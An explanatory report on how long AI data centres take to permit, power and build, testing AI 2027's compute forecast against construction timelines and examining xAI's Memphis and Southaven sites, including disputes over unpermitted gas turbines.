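# Construction labour, permits and siting as limits on AI scenario timelines

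## How a data centre gets built and how long each stage takes

A data centre is a building, or a campus of buildings, that holds computers and the electrical and cooling equipment they need. Those now being built for artificial intelligence (AI) are far larger than earlier ones, and the biggest will draw a gigawatt (GW) or more. One gigawatt is enough for around a million American homes, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing power behind AI. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the cost at about $38 billion for each gigawatt that reaches the computers, including $12 billion for land, buildings and utility works.

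People who write scenarios of rapid AI progress usually assume that companies will finish enough data centres by particular dates. Whether they can depends on a long sequence of jobs, several of which start years before anyone pours concrete.

### Before construction

A developer first needs site control, meaning a legal hold on the land. This can be ownership, a signed purchase agreement, a long lease or an exclusivity agreement, according to *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026). The article comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data-centre forecasts to investors. Zoning comes next. If local rules reserve the land for another use, the developer must ask the county or city to rezone it, which usually means public hearings and a vote. Large companies hold several sites at once, partly because some rezoning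 requests fail.

Environmental permits come next. Even a data centre that takes all its electricity from the grid normally needs an air permit, because its diesel backup generators pollute. Gas turbines on the site need one too, and local authorities may also require water and building permits. *The Wild Wild West Of LEGO Datacenters*, another SemiAnalysis study (Bontigui, Wen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), allows 12 to 13 months for permitting and assumes that none of it overlaps with construction. S&P Global, the financial-data company, gives one to two years.

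The grid connection is arranged in parallel with these stages. The developer asks the utility for a certain amount of power, and the utility studies whether its network can carry the load, plans any upgrades, buys equipment, builds the lines and substation, and gets regulators to approve the work. A developer who cannot wait may generate power at the data centre instead, without using the public grid. This is not always quicker, since a large gas-fired plant takes around six years from planning to completion, according to S&P Global, but smaller mobile turbines arrive sooner. SpaceX now starts some buildings well before it decides how to power them, according to SemiAnalysis findings reported in Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute*.

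Developers also need to order equipment early. Transformers change the voltage of incoming electricity, and switchgear distributes it and cuts it off when something fails. Bontigui and colleagues put the lead time for both (the wait between deciding to obtain something and having it) at 12 to 18 months, and a custom design can add about eight weeks. This is why hyperscalers, the companies such as Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft that build and run very large data centres, order equipment long before they put up walls. The developer QTS keeps about 7 million square feet of warehouse space in Kansas to stock equipment before a particular building needs it.

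### On the site

Once crews break ground, Bontigui and colleagues divide the work on a conventional 50-megawatt building (a megawatt, MW, is a thousandth of a gigawatt) into four blocks:

| Stage | Months | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Groundworks | 4–6 | Crews clear and level the land and pour foundations |
| Shell | 2.5–4.5 | Structure, walls and roof go up |
| Fit-out | 7–11 | Electricians and pipefitters install power and cooling |
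| Commissioning | 3–8 | Engineers test the systems before handover |

The shortest estimates for each stage add up to 16.5 months and the longest to 29.5, but the paper puts the usual total at 18 to 24. The schedule for an ordinary project in Texas is roughly in line with this. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2025) lists a two-storey data centre near Dallas with a planned start in January 2026 and completion in March 2028, or 25 months.

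The shell is the shortest of the four stages. Fit-out takes longest because it is so labour-intensive, requiring about 12,000 hours of field work per megawatt. A 50 MW hall needs 600,000 hours, with some 300 workers on it at the peak.

Commissioning is hard to speed up because only part of it can be done in the factory. Engineers can test a power module there, then start it up and test it again on site. The last test runs every system together while the engineers simulate failures, such as losing the main supply, so the utility feed, generators and batteries must all be in place on site. Some developers who claim schedules of six to nine months achieve them partly by cutting commissioning short, which Bontigui and colleagues regard as moving the risk into operations.

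Much of the other work can overlap. Building Design+Construction's *What hyperscale data centers teach the construction industry* reports that designers and suppliers worked at the same time on the campus in Abilene, Texas, that Oracle and OpenAI use, and that builders broke ground ten weeks after the first design meeting. Factories can also assemble whole electrical rooms while crews are still digging foundations. Bontigui and colleagues estimate that a builder who uses this modular approach throughout can finish in 12 to 18 months. The physical steps must still happen in order, because the shell rests on the foundations, most of the fit-out needs a roof over it, and the final test needs everything in place.

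Large campuses open one building at a time, so they often reach full capacity years after first power. Epoch AI notes that companies do not always make these phases clear when they announce a site.

### The critical path

The critical path is the chain of dependent steps that determines the finishing date. A delay to any of these steps delays the whole project, but a delay to other work may not affect that date.

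One example is the building labelled DC01 in *You Knew Before the Financial Times Did*, by SynMax, a firm that watches construction sites by satellite and sells forecasts of when they will open. Its images showed land clearing on 3 September 2025 and the first structures on 3 March 2026. The shell was still going up on 23 April, and the proposed opening date was 30 June, less than four months after the first structures appeared.

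If the remaining stages took the shortest times that Bontigui and colleagues give, the shell would be complete in mid-May 2026, the fit-out in mid-December and commissioning in mid-March 2027. With mid-range times, commissioning would finish at about the start of August 2027. SynMax's median forecast is 20 April 2027, towards the early end of that range. These stage lengths describe a conventional 50 MW building, so they are only a rough guide to DC01, but no plausible stage lengths would allow completion by June 2026.

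If switchgear took 12 to 18 months to arrive and electricians were to start in mid-May 2026, the developer had to order it between November 2024 and May 2025, before anyone had cleared the land. If the developer had ordered it on the day of clearing, the shell would have been finished before the switchgear arrived, and the wait would have delayed the project.

Power and chips have separate schedules from construction. Bontigui and colleagues define the opening date as the latest of three dates: when the building is ready, when power is available and when the chips arrive. If the utility could not connect DC01 until October 2027, finishing the building before then would not make it open any sooner.

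### Three clocks

Much of the disagreement about how long a data centre takes comes from people starting the clock at different events.

Delivering a data centre can take more than four years from the purchase of the land, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. That includes zoning, permits, the wait for power and any time the land sits idle.

Building a data centre takes about a year and a half from land clearing. For the four buildings with dates in SynMax's April 2026 list, the firm's median forecasts range from 15 to 21 months after clearing and average about 18. This is a small sample, and SynMax chose the buildings mostly as examples of delay. However, SynMax's *Datacenter Delays are a $3 Billion Earnings Problem* (2026) reports similar timing, with half of the projects that companies had promised for the last quarter of 2025 having cleared their land by June 2024. Construction may also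 be getting faster. In SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026), a review of 138 projects due in 2025, the median build was five months shorter than in the firm's older records.

Time to power is the wait for electricity after a developer requests it, though some sources count from site selection instead. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026), published in *Electrical Contractor* magazine, cites the property firm JLL for an average wait of four years in the United States, up from 12 to 18 months in 2022. The wait varies widely between regions.

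So a builder can truthfully claim one year for a project that took four. Here is an invented project that opens in January 2026, with each construction stage inside the ranges above:

| Event | Date | Time until opening |
|---|---|---|
| Developer buys land and requests power | January 2022 | 4 years |
| Developer applies for permits | June 2023 | 2 years 7 months |
| Crews clear the land | July 2024 | 18 months |
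| First steel goes up | December 2024 | 13 months |
| Electricians start the fit-out | March 2025 | 10 months |

The contractor, who arrived when the steel did, built the data centre in about a year, but the developer waited four years in total. Both figures are accurate, and press releases tend to give the shorter one.

Build times also depend on what counts as finished. At Abilene the builders handed over the first data halls after 11 months, and all eight halls in the first two buildings took just under 18 months. Lovely warns about contracts that treat a project as substantially complete when the building is ready, whether or not it has electricity. Writers also use terms loosely. Lovely gives 18 to 24 months for "the shell", while Bontigui and colleagues give the same range for the entire job, from groundbreaking to readiness for computers.

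In Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX Could Match Google’s 27-Year Data Center Buildout In 18 Months*, SemiAnalysis analysts describe most of the industry as trying to achieve build times of 8 to 12 months. The same firm's conventional baseline in July was 18 to 24 months. The shorter figure may be a target, refer to prefabricated buildings, or be measured from a later event.

### Which gigawatts count

Announced capacity is whatever number of gigawatts a company names in a press release or filing, whether or not it has land, permits, power and money. Knuhtsen and colleagues start to take a project seriously once it has at least two, and preferably three, of secured land, a defined power supply and approved permits. They also look for orders of long-lead equipment, because those require deposits. The gap can be very wide. Nearly 600 American projects, with more than 30 GW between them, at one time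 claimed a 2026 opening, and by April SynMax thought about 10 GW likely. (Analysts dispute how many of the missing projects are late and how many were never real.)

Capacity under construction is a firmer measure, but sources define the start of construction differently. Epoch AI and SynMax count a site once land clearing begins, while Cleanview, a firm that tracks American energy and data-centre projects, counts it only once there are foundations and steel. Using that stricter test, Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* counted 58 GW under construction in the United States in November 2026, compared with 65 GW already operating.

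SynMax's *The Megawatt Is the Bottleneck* argues for the earlier milestone because SynMax has never seen a developer cancel a project after clearing the land. That may be true, but a project can stall without being cancelled. Cleanview's *The World's Largest Planned Data Center Is Running Into Trouble* reports that a company called Fermi began clearing land at its Texas site in October 2025. In April 2026, Fermi's website described the first stage of construction as complete, but Cleanview saw in satellite images that no data-centre building had begun to go up.

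Energised capacity has a working power supply and can run equipment. A finished building may still lack power. SynMax forecasts when construction will end. Its *How Accurate Is Our Data Center Forecasting?* says the firm checks for power separately, using drones with thermal cameras.

For all of these categories, facility power is the total electricity a site can draw, and IT power is the part that reaches the computers. The rest goes to cooling, lighting and electrical losses. Facility power is typically about 1.3 times IT power. Without better evidence, Epoch AI assumes a ratio of 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for everyone else. For one 1.2 GW site, Epoch AI (2026) projects 857 MW of IT power and computing capacity of about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, where one H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100 chip. Calculating the number of chips from the full 1.2 GW would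 overstate the site's computing capacity by 40%.

### How Epoch AI dates a site

Several dates in later cases come from Epoch AI, whose database covered an estimated 46% (range 30% to 79%) of the world's AI computing capacity in December 2026. Its researchers use satellite images, permits and company statements.

Epoch AI records three milestones: the start of construction, the date a site is "first operational", and the date facility power reaches 1 GW. Construction starts with the first visible clearing or building work, or with a local permit that shows it. A site is "first operational" at the first sign of live electrical load, which Epoch AI infers from documents or from images of a finished building with its cooling and power equipment in place.

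Photographs can't show when servers receive power, so Epoch AI estimates the second milestone partly by assuming that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete. If the cooling or power equipment is still missing by then, the researchers push the date back until they see it.

Epoch AI's 150-day default looks short. Fit-out and commissioning together take at least twice that long, ten months or more, in the SemiAnalysis figures. Some of the gap may arise because Epoch AI estimates when a campus has its first live load, while SemiAnalysis estimates when a whole hall is ready for use, and because the biggest AI builders prefabricate more than most. The rule about missing equipment should catch the worst errors, but equipment on a roof may not yet be connected, so a "first operational" date that rests only on the 150 days is better read as an early estimate.

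The researchers estimate a data centre's IT power by counting its cooling units and estimating how much heat each can remove. They expect such an estimate to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. At Abilene, they estimated one building's facility power in six separate ways, got answers from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW.

Start and finish dates are also hard to establish. Free satellite images are available about every three days but show little detail, sharper images are sporadic, and clouds can block the view. Some companies call a site "operational" when it draws power, others when its computers are running. Outside checks are still useful. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images with company announcements for a site in the United Arab Emirates and one in Memphis, and found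 inconsistencies at both.

Epoch AI uses past cases to estimate how long sites still under construction will take. In November 2025, the time from the start of construction to 1 GW ranged from 1 to 3.6 years across the sites it tracked, though the low end was xAI's own projection. By July 2026, Epoch AI was using a median of 2 to 2.5 years from land clearing. For the 1.2 GW site above, where clearing began in September 2025, this gave a date of about January 2028. Epoch AI entered the end of 2028 instead because it considered delays more likely than speedups and the base rate unproven.

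## What AI 2027 and similar scenarios assume about construction

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published AI 2027, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which by March 2027 has an AI that can do the job of its best programmer. In the ending where the company races ahead, it has an AI much better than the best human at every mental task by December 2027. AI 2027 also has an ending in which the company slows down. OpenBrain needs millions of chips to build these systems, and buildings with power to house the chips.

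The figures for both come from *Compute Forecast* (2025), a supplement by co-author Romeo Dean. Dean expects the world's AI data centres to need 15 GW in 2025, 29 GW in 2026 and 62 GW in 2027, with about 50 GW of that 62 GW in the United States. He does not ask whether anyone can build that much in time.

### From chips to gigawatts

Dean starts with the factories that make chips. He estimates that the world's stock of AI chips was equivalent to 10 million H100s in March 2025 and expects it to reach 100 million by December 2027, growing about 2.25-fold a year. That rate is the product of a 1.35-fold yearly gain from better chip designs and a 1.65-fold yearly gain from higher output.

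Three inputs could limit AI chip output: wafers, the silicon discs on which manufacturers print chips; advanced packaging, which joins the processor to its memory; and high-bandwidth memory, which feeds the processor data quickly enough. Dean thinks wafers are very unlikely to be the problem before 2028. In 2023, AI chips used at most 3% of the capacity of the two most advanced production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. Even if AI chip output doubled every year, it would need only about 40% of those lines' capacity by 2027.

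AI 2027's compute forecast treats packaging and memory as the main limits on AI chip production. It projects that manufacturers will double their capacity for each every year, then divides by 1.2 because newer designs are harder to make, which gives production growth of roughly 1.65x a year.

Electricity comes at the end of the calculation:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents made that year | 5 million | 11 million | 25 million | 60 million |
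| Total available | 8.5 million | 18 million | 40 million | 100 million |
| Power for each | 1,000 W | 750 W | 700 W | 550 W |
| Total power requirement | 9 GW | 15 GW | 29 GW | 62 GW |

The last column shows that the power figure comes from the chip count. Sixty million H100-equivalents at 550 watts each need 33 GW, which is exactly the increase from 29 to 62 GW. (The earlier years match to within 4 GW.) The bottom row is therefore the electricity that the chips would use if they were housed and connected. The calculation has no step in which a shortage of buildings reduces the number of working chips.

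The 550-watt figure looks reasonable. Epoch AI's projection for the 1.2 GW site described earlier implies 480 watts of facility power per H100-equivalent. If all the chips made in 2027 were that efficient, they would need 29 GW instead of 33 GW.

Dean compares the demand with supply only once, noting that 50 GW would be around 3.5% of American generating capacity, which he expects to rise from 1,280 to 1,350 GW. Average output is a fairer comparison, because data centres run day and night. Generating capacity is what every power station could produce at full output, which wind and solar farms seldom reach. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts the country's average output at around 500 GW, and 50 GW would be a tenth of that. Spare capacity elsewhere in the country also doesn't help a developer whose own utility has no room on its lines.

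### Labour, permits and siting in the story

The supplement does not discuss construction workers, permits, land or grid connections. Its most demanding assumption about building appears in a passage on chip ownership. It assumes that the leading AI company, which rents its computing power until then, builds its own data centres in late 2026 and during 2027, and owns about 6% of the world's AI chips by the end of 2027. At 550 watts each, these chips would need 3.3 GW.

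If work began in the autumn of 2026, the company would have about 15 months. That is less than SemiAnalysis's conventional schedule allows for a single 50 MW building, even with every permit already granted. A company could still manage it by buying sites that someone else had started, or by working on many campuses at once with prefabricated parts. Dean doesn't discuss how the company would do it.

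AI 2027 mentions construction occasionally, usually when it is going well. In a note on late 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland give OpenBrain a network of campuses that draws 2 GW, with enough construction under way to at least double that through 2026. Spreading the chips over several campuses makes siting easier, since no single place has to supply all the power.

In AI 2027, the choice of site matters most in China. The government concentrates its AI chips beside the Tianwan nuclear power station, and by mid-2026 the site has enough power for the largest single cluster in the world. Kokotajlo and Lifland add that China is at least a year away from having the chips to fill it. American companies can have the opposite problem, with chips but nowhere to power them.

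AI 2027 mentions American permits only in passing. OpenBrain wants good relations with the White House partly because it can cut red tape and override state laws, but the scenario doesn't apply this to data centres in particular, and no American project in the months before October 2027 waits for a permit. Ten thousand people protest against AI in Washington in 2026, and by July 2027 60% of Americans disapprove of OpenBrain, but nobody in the story persuades a county to refuse a rezoning.

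In AI 2027, officials want to give OpenBrain more computing power quickly. In August 2027 they draw up a plan to take data centres from its competitors under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry. The plan would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. One realistic aspect of the plan is that taking over a working data centre is far quicker than building one.

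AI 2027 contains little about labour and permits until 2028, in its race ending. To speed up their military build-up, America and China create special economic zones for new factories and laboratories, where "red tape is waived". High pay attracts people who have lost their jobs to AI, and a superintelligent AI directs them through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses, explaining every detail of the construction work.

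AI 2027 recognises that construction needs workers and permits, and it addresses both with special economic zones. But the zones depend on a superintelligence that arrives only in December 2027 in the scenario, by which time all 62 GW of data centres must already be running. The zones could therefore speed up only later construction, not the data centres used to train the superintelligence.

### The implied build rate

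Going from 29 GW to 62 GW in one year means adding 33 GW worldwide. If the United States gets the same share of the new capacity as it has of the total (50 GW out of 62), it has to add about 27 GW.

The starting point is somewhat uncertain. A panel of figures in AI 2027 gives 38 GW worldwide for 2026, including 33 GW in the United States, instead of Dean's 29 GW. On those numbers, the 2027 build is lower, at 24 GW worldwide and 17 GW in the United States, because more of it happens in 2026. The total at the end of 2027 is the same.

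The most convenient comparison is with Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026), which has yearly additions for the whole American industry. All figures are in gigawatts:

| Year | AI only, worldwide (Dean) | AI only, US (at a constant share of Dean's total) | All data centres, US (Goldman Sachs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 6 | 5 | 8.5 |
| 2026 | 14 | 11 | 13.6 |
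| 2027 | 33 | 27 | 36.3 |

Dean's figures are for the power that AI chips would need, while Goldman Sachs counts the capacity of all new data centres, including those for ordinary business computing, web services and storage. A company can also replace older servers in an existing building with AI chips, which would add to the AI columns but not to the last one.

On this rough comparison, the United States would have to add more than three times as much capacity for AI alone in 2027 as it added for all purposes in 2025. Over 2026 and 2027 together, AI would have to take about three-quarters of the capacity Goldman Sachs lists. That share is high but not absurd, since AI is the main reason for the boom.

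Goldman Sachs describes both the 13.6 GW and the 36.3 GW as scheduled additions, and expects only 50% to 60% of scheduled capacity to arrive on time. If that discount applies to both figures, about 26 GW would arrive on time over the two years for all purposes. AI 2027 needs about 38 GW for AI alone, so the scenario would be out of reach.

However, Goldman Sachs seems to have applied the discount already. After adjusting for delays, it expects 11.5 GW in the last three quarters of 2026, on top of 2.2 GW in the first. The total, 13.7 GW, is almost the same as the "scheduled" figure. Goldman Sachs also forecasts total American capacity of roughly 95 GW at the end of 2027. Its figures for 2025 imply about 44 GW at the end of that year, and the total only reaches 95 GW if the additions for 2026 and 2027 are both counted in full. If Goldman Sachs really expects 36.3 GW to open in 2027, then AI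 2027's American build is within the range that a mainstream forecaster thinks likely, though at the high end.

The schedule is tight in either case. Construction usually takes 18 to 24 months, so a building due to open in December 2027 had to break ground between December 2025 and June 2026. One due to open in the middle of 2027 had to start six months earlier. Goldman Sachs thinks heavy spending could cut construction to as little as a year, which would allow some later starts. Cleanview's count of 58 GW under construction in November 2026 suggests that there are enough unfinished buildings for 2027, but it is uncertain whether enough of them will have power and open on time.

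Epoch AI is much less optimistic than either. In the overview published with its Frontier Data Centers Hub, it expected American AI data centres to need 20 to 30 GW by late 2027, around half of Dean's figure.

### How much power AI uses already

Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW. The world therefore appears to have reached Dean's forecast for 2026 a year early.

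Epoch AI's power estimate is weaker evidence about construction than it looks, because it is based on chip sales rather than completed data centres. Epoch AI takes the number of chips that the five largest manufacturers sold, multiplies it by each chip's maximum rated power, then multiplies by 2.5 to cover servers, networking, cooling and other equipment. The estimate therefore counts a chip in a warehouse, or one running at half power, the same as one running at full power in a data centre.

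Dean and Epoch AI also allow different amounts of power for the same chip. Dean assumes that an H100 and everything that supports it need 1,000 watts. Nvidia rates the most common version of the H100 at 700 watts, so Epoch AI's method gives 1,750 watts. This difference could explain much of the gap between Dean's 15 GW for 2025 and Epoch AI's 30 GW. If so, chip sales were roughly on the path Dean expected, and the early arrival is mostly a difference in accounting.

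Epoch AI's later descriptions are vaguer. According to the summary of a July 2026 guide in its *AI data centers*, AI draws "tens of gigawatts globally", comparable to New York State. The state's peak demand is about 31 GW.

Forecasts of AI's electricity use offer a separate check. According to Tom's Hardware, the research firm Gartner expects data centres worldwide to use 565 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2026, of which AI servers will use 31%. That is about 175 TWh, or an average of 20 GW, excluding cooling. Capacity has to be higher than average use, so 29 GW by the end of 2026 is about what one would expect.

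The American part of the forecast is in more doubt. Gartner expects dedicated AI data centres in the United States to use about 68 TWh in 2026, an average of about 8 GW. Dean's figures imply around 23 GW of American capacity by the end of the year, and the panel in the story shows 33 GW. Some of the difference must come from AI chips in mixed-use buildings, from idle time, and from comparing a yearly average with a year-end peak, but these effects would have to be very large to close the whole gap. Epoch AI's overview put the American total at about 5 GW when the Hub was launched, which is also hard to reconcile with its own figure of 30 GW for chips sold worldwide.

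Dean's world total for 2026 is therefore probably about right. His assumption that four-fifths of it would be in the United States has much less support, and it matters here because American permits, utilities and electricians delay only American sites.

### Two accounts that begin with power

Other writers have started instead with the buildings and their electricity. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, examined what it would take to build 5 GW computing clusters in the United States within five years. It recognises the same packaging and memory shortages as Dean, but points out that these affect data centres everywhere, and identifies power as the particular American problem.

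IFP describes delays of ten years in getting permits for new transmission lines and connecting power stations to the grid. It proposes avoiding the grid by generating electricity at the data centre, first with gas turbines and existing nuclear plants, and later with small reactors and geothermal energy. IFP thinks companies will have to build most new AI capacity abroad if American generation grows only as fast as forecasters expected, adding about 30 GW by 2030.

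IFP also works out how far a company can go without a bigger cluster. The company can train a model for up to about 14 months, after which it would do better to wait for newer chips. This longer training reduces the computing speed it needs by a factor of up to 4.4. Using its chips more efficiently gives a further factor of 2.5 at the very most. The computing power that goes into the largest models grows about fivefold each year, so the combined factor of 11 makes up for around 18 months of growth.

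A company whose new campus is late could therefore keep up for a while by running the old one longer. This would help OpenBrain less, because in Dean's scenario it starts no large new training runs from scratch in 2027. By the end of that year, it devotes 35% of its computing power to research experiments, where the aim is quick results.

In *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?*, Bye blames delays mainly on permits. Developers need them for the power station, the transmission line and the data centre, and any of these can take years. Her example is a line between Kansas and Indiana that has been stuck for over a decade because some of the 1,700 landowners along the route refuse to agree. One of her sources, the researcher Konstantin Pilz, calls permitting the main reason the United States isn't building power plants much faster. Dean also thanks Pilz for help with his supplement.

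Bye expects between a handful and a few dozen sites of 1 GW in the United States by 2030, and very probably no more than three of 5 GW. Her main remedy is permitting reform. Congress could change the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires environmental reviews of projects that need federal approval, and regulators could standardise air permits for smaller sources of pollution.

IFP and Bye both think governments can shorten the legal delays, but neither thinks this would make construction instant. Bye cites IFP's estimate of at least three years to build a gas plant with carbon capture, and other estimates of five years or more for large plants. The 3.6 GW West County Energy Center in Florida, one of the biggest in the country, took five years to complete after it had its permit. A large plant begun when AI 2027 came out would have opened between 2028 and 2030, even if every permit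 had been ready that day. To meet a 2027 deadline, developers have to rely on grid connections they requested years ago, existing power stations, and smaller turbines that they can install quickly.

Permitting reform also does little to relieve the shortage of workers. Goldman Sachs lists labour and supply-chain shortages as the most common causes of delay. Bye mentions a need for skilled workers only when she discusses chip factories.

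### How the authors defend the forecast

AI 2027 gives 2027 as the single most likely year for the arrival of AI that matches humans generally, but it puts the median estimates somewhat later and doesn't claim that events will probably follow its dates. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for the "intelligence explosion", the period when AI rapidly improves itself, had moved to 2028 by publication, and the story stayed in 2027 partly because changing it would have been annoying. AI 2027 also allows that progress during 2027 could be up to five times slower or faster than in the story.

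A scenario that describes the most likely course of events can reasonably leave out some construction delays. A building can finish a few months early or several years late, so its most likely completion date is earlier than the average one. Such a scenario will therefore contain fewer delays than readers should expect, and it is reasonable to ask readers to treat it as conditional on things going smoothly.

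It doesn't cover the power figures very well, though. Dean separates the parts of his supplement that depend on the story from those that don't. OpenBrain's use of its chips depends on rapid AI progress, but he calls the forecast of worldwide chip production "relatively informed and independent of the AI 2027 scenario". That section includes the path from 15 to 62 GW. He presents it as an ordinary forecast, so it is fair to ask whether anyone can build that much capacity.

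Dean could reply that the supply of chips has grown quickly for years despite permits, labour shortages and slow utilities, so any trend based on that growth already includes the usual delays. This is a good argument for 2025 and 2026, and the world total for 2026 supports it, but it is weaker for 2027. By his figures, the world added 6 GW of AI capacity in 2025 and must add 33 GW in 2027. A shortage of electricians or substations that hardly mattered at 6 GW a year could easily become the main limit at 33 GW.

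## Memphis and New Albany: the fastest builds

People who think the industry can add 33 GW of AI capacity in a year are likely to cite Memphis, Tennessee. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which merged into SpaceX in February 2026, says it got its first data centre there running in 122 days. It then built a second one, which by June 2026 had more power than any other site in Epoch AI's data. Meta has put up structures even faster by using tents, most likely on its campus in New Albany, Ohio.

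### Colossus

Musk announced the first data centre, Colossus, on 2 September 2024. In a post quoted by Fortune (2024), he wrote that xAI had brought 100,000 H100 chips online that weekend and that the whole job had taken 122 days, which puts the start in early May. Fortune reports that xAI selected the site only in June, which would shorten the build to two to three months. Perhaps xAI started work in May and made its choice public in June. About four months from start to first training still looks right. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus had 35 MW of IT power on 11 August and 139 MW on 2 September, which fits Musk's account.

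Contractors had quoted 18 to 24 months for xAI's first Memphis cluster, according to Introl's *xAI's Memphis Colossus*. xAI avoided much of that by moving into a factory that the appliance maker Electrolux had closed in 2020. The walls and roof were already there, although Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, describe the cluster as built "from scratch". Groundworks and the shell take 6.5 to 10.5 months in the conventional schedule from Bontigui and colleagues, so the factory explains perhaps half of the 14 to 20 months that xAI saved against the quotes. The rest must have come from doing the fit-out and testing much faster than usual.

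The factory's grid connection helped far less. Introl puts it at 15 MW, less than half of what the computers needed in August and about a ninth of what they needed by September. The Tennessee Valley Authority, the region's public power company, approved more than 100 MW for the site, according to Data Center Frontier's *The Colossus Supercomputer*. The grid supply eventually reached 300 MW. Rather than wait for it, xAI used mobile gas generators, which Cleanview says arrived in June 2024, three months before the first cluster started. By May 2025 the site also had 168 large Tesla batteries.

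The 122 days also cover only the first part of Colossus. IT power reached 278 MW in February 2025, more than five months after Musk's announcement, and 340 MW in July.

### Colossus 2

xAI began clearing land for Colossus 2 on 28 February 2025, next to an existing building, according to the log of satellite images in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026). On 8 September the site had enough chillers for about 200 MW, but xAI had not fully connected the gas turbines that would power it. By 19 October the turbines looked connected, and Epoch AI thinks the first cluster was running. First power therefore took six to eight months from land clearing.

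*SpaceX Has Two AI Compute Stories; Only One Generates Revenue* reports that SpaceX's share prospectus claims a much shorter time for the first cluster, 91 days, against an industry benchmark of about two years for a 100 MW site on undeveloped land. If the cluster started running between Epoch AI's two images, the 91 days began between 9 June and 20 July, more than three months after clearing. SpaceX seems to count from a late starting point, so the comparison with the two-year benchmark exaggerates its speed. Still, even eight months is very fast. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* cites SemiAnalysis for around 15 months at other large training clusters.

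The table below shows the later stages. The IT power figures are Epoch AI's estimates, and the last column gives a range for facility power, calculated as 1.2 to 1.4 times IT power.

| Date | Months from land clearing | IT power | Facility power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 October 2025 | 8 | 239 MW | 290–330 MW |
| 13 January 2026 | 10 | 239 MW | 290–330 MW |
| 6 April 2026 | 13 | 490 MW | 590–690 MW |
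| 15 June 2026 | 15 | 946 MW | 1,140–1,320 MW |
| 25 February 2027 (projected) | 24 | 1,531 MW | 1,840–2,140 MW |

Epoch AI's research, as reported by Quartz (2026), forecast that this site would reach a gigawatt of facility power in 12 months. Twelve months after land clearing, at the end of February 2026, the site had at most about 690 MW. It passed a gigawatt between 6 April and 15 June, so the forecast was five weeks to three and a half months too early, a small error for a construction project of this size.

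Reaching a gigawatt of IT power takes longer. Colossus 2 was just short of that in June 2026. Its next large increase depends on a third building, whose roof was half complete at the time. Epoch AI expects that building to be ready in February 2027, two years after land clearing.

The June figure is an estimate based partly on chip numbers in SpaceX's prospectus. The cooling equipment visible in the images would support about 850 MW of IT power and the turbines about 900 MW, both a little below 946 MW. Even 850 MW of IT power implies slightly more than a gigawatt of facility power, so the site had almost certainly passed one gigawatt by June.

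Musk's announcements were much less accurate. On 17 January 2026 he posted that Colossus 2 was already the world's first gigawatt training cluster and would reach 1.5 GW in April. 3DTested reported that satellite images showed only 350 MW of cooling. In April the site had less than half of the promised 1.5 GW. Someone who relied on his posts would have been wrong about the site's capacity by several months, but not by several years.

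### The turbines without air permits

Both data centres opened on time because xAI ran gas turbines without air permits. Mobile engines can be exempt from the usual permit, and xAI said its turbines qualified.

In May 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center published aerial photographs of 35 turbines operating at Colossus in Memphis. On 2 July the county health department gave xAI a permit for 15, according to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk’s xAI Under Fire In Memphis Over Gas Emissions* (2025). The law centre appealed on behalf of the civil rights group NAACP and one other group. xAI said it was following every rule and called the appeal politically driven. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit Against Elon Musk's AI* reports that xAI removed the other 20 turbines.

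The county's permit came ten months after the first cluster started. Epoch AI's estimate of IT power at Colossus fell from 340 MW in July 2025 to 268 MW in September, then returned to 340 MW by November. The dip is a possible sign that permitting limited the site's power. Losing the turbines could explain it, but so could work on the cooling system.

For Colossus 2, xAI put the turbines about a mile away, across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Epoch AI suggests xAI may have done this to get approval faster. In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator wrote that it understood the turbines to be "mobile" and "temporary" because each would stay on a flatbed trailer, and it required no permit. The federal Environmental Protection Agency took the opposite view in January 2026, according to Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*.

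On 10 March 2026 the state approved a permanent plant with 41 turbines, despite opposition at public hearings that hundreds of residents attended. According to HNGN's *Elon Musk's AI Company xAI to Build Power Plant in Southaven* (2026), a spokesperson said the draft permit met every legal and technical requirement. The plant's permit didn't cover the temporary turbines already running, and on 14 April the NAACP sued over them. In its complaint, the NAACP counted at least 27 turbines with a combined capacity of 495 MW, most of what Colossus 2 could then draw. The number of turbines had risen to 69 by October.

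The Justice Department joined the case in June and asked the court to dismiss it, calling the data centre a matter of national security. Judge Debra Brown let the department take part but refused its request on 19 October. On 30 October she also refused xAI's request to dismiss the case. She ruled that the turbines were not mobile sources under Mississippi's rules, as The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* reports. She has not decided whether xAI broke the law, or whether to order the turbines off while the case continues.

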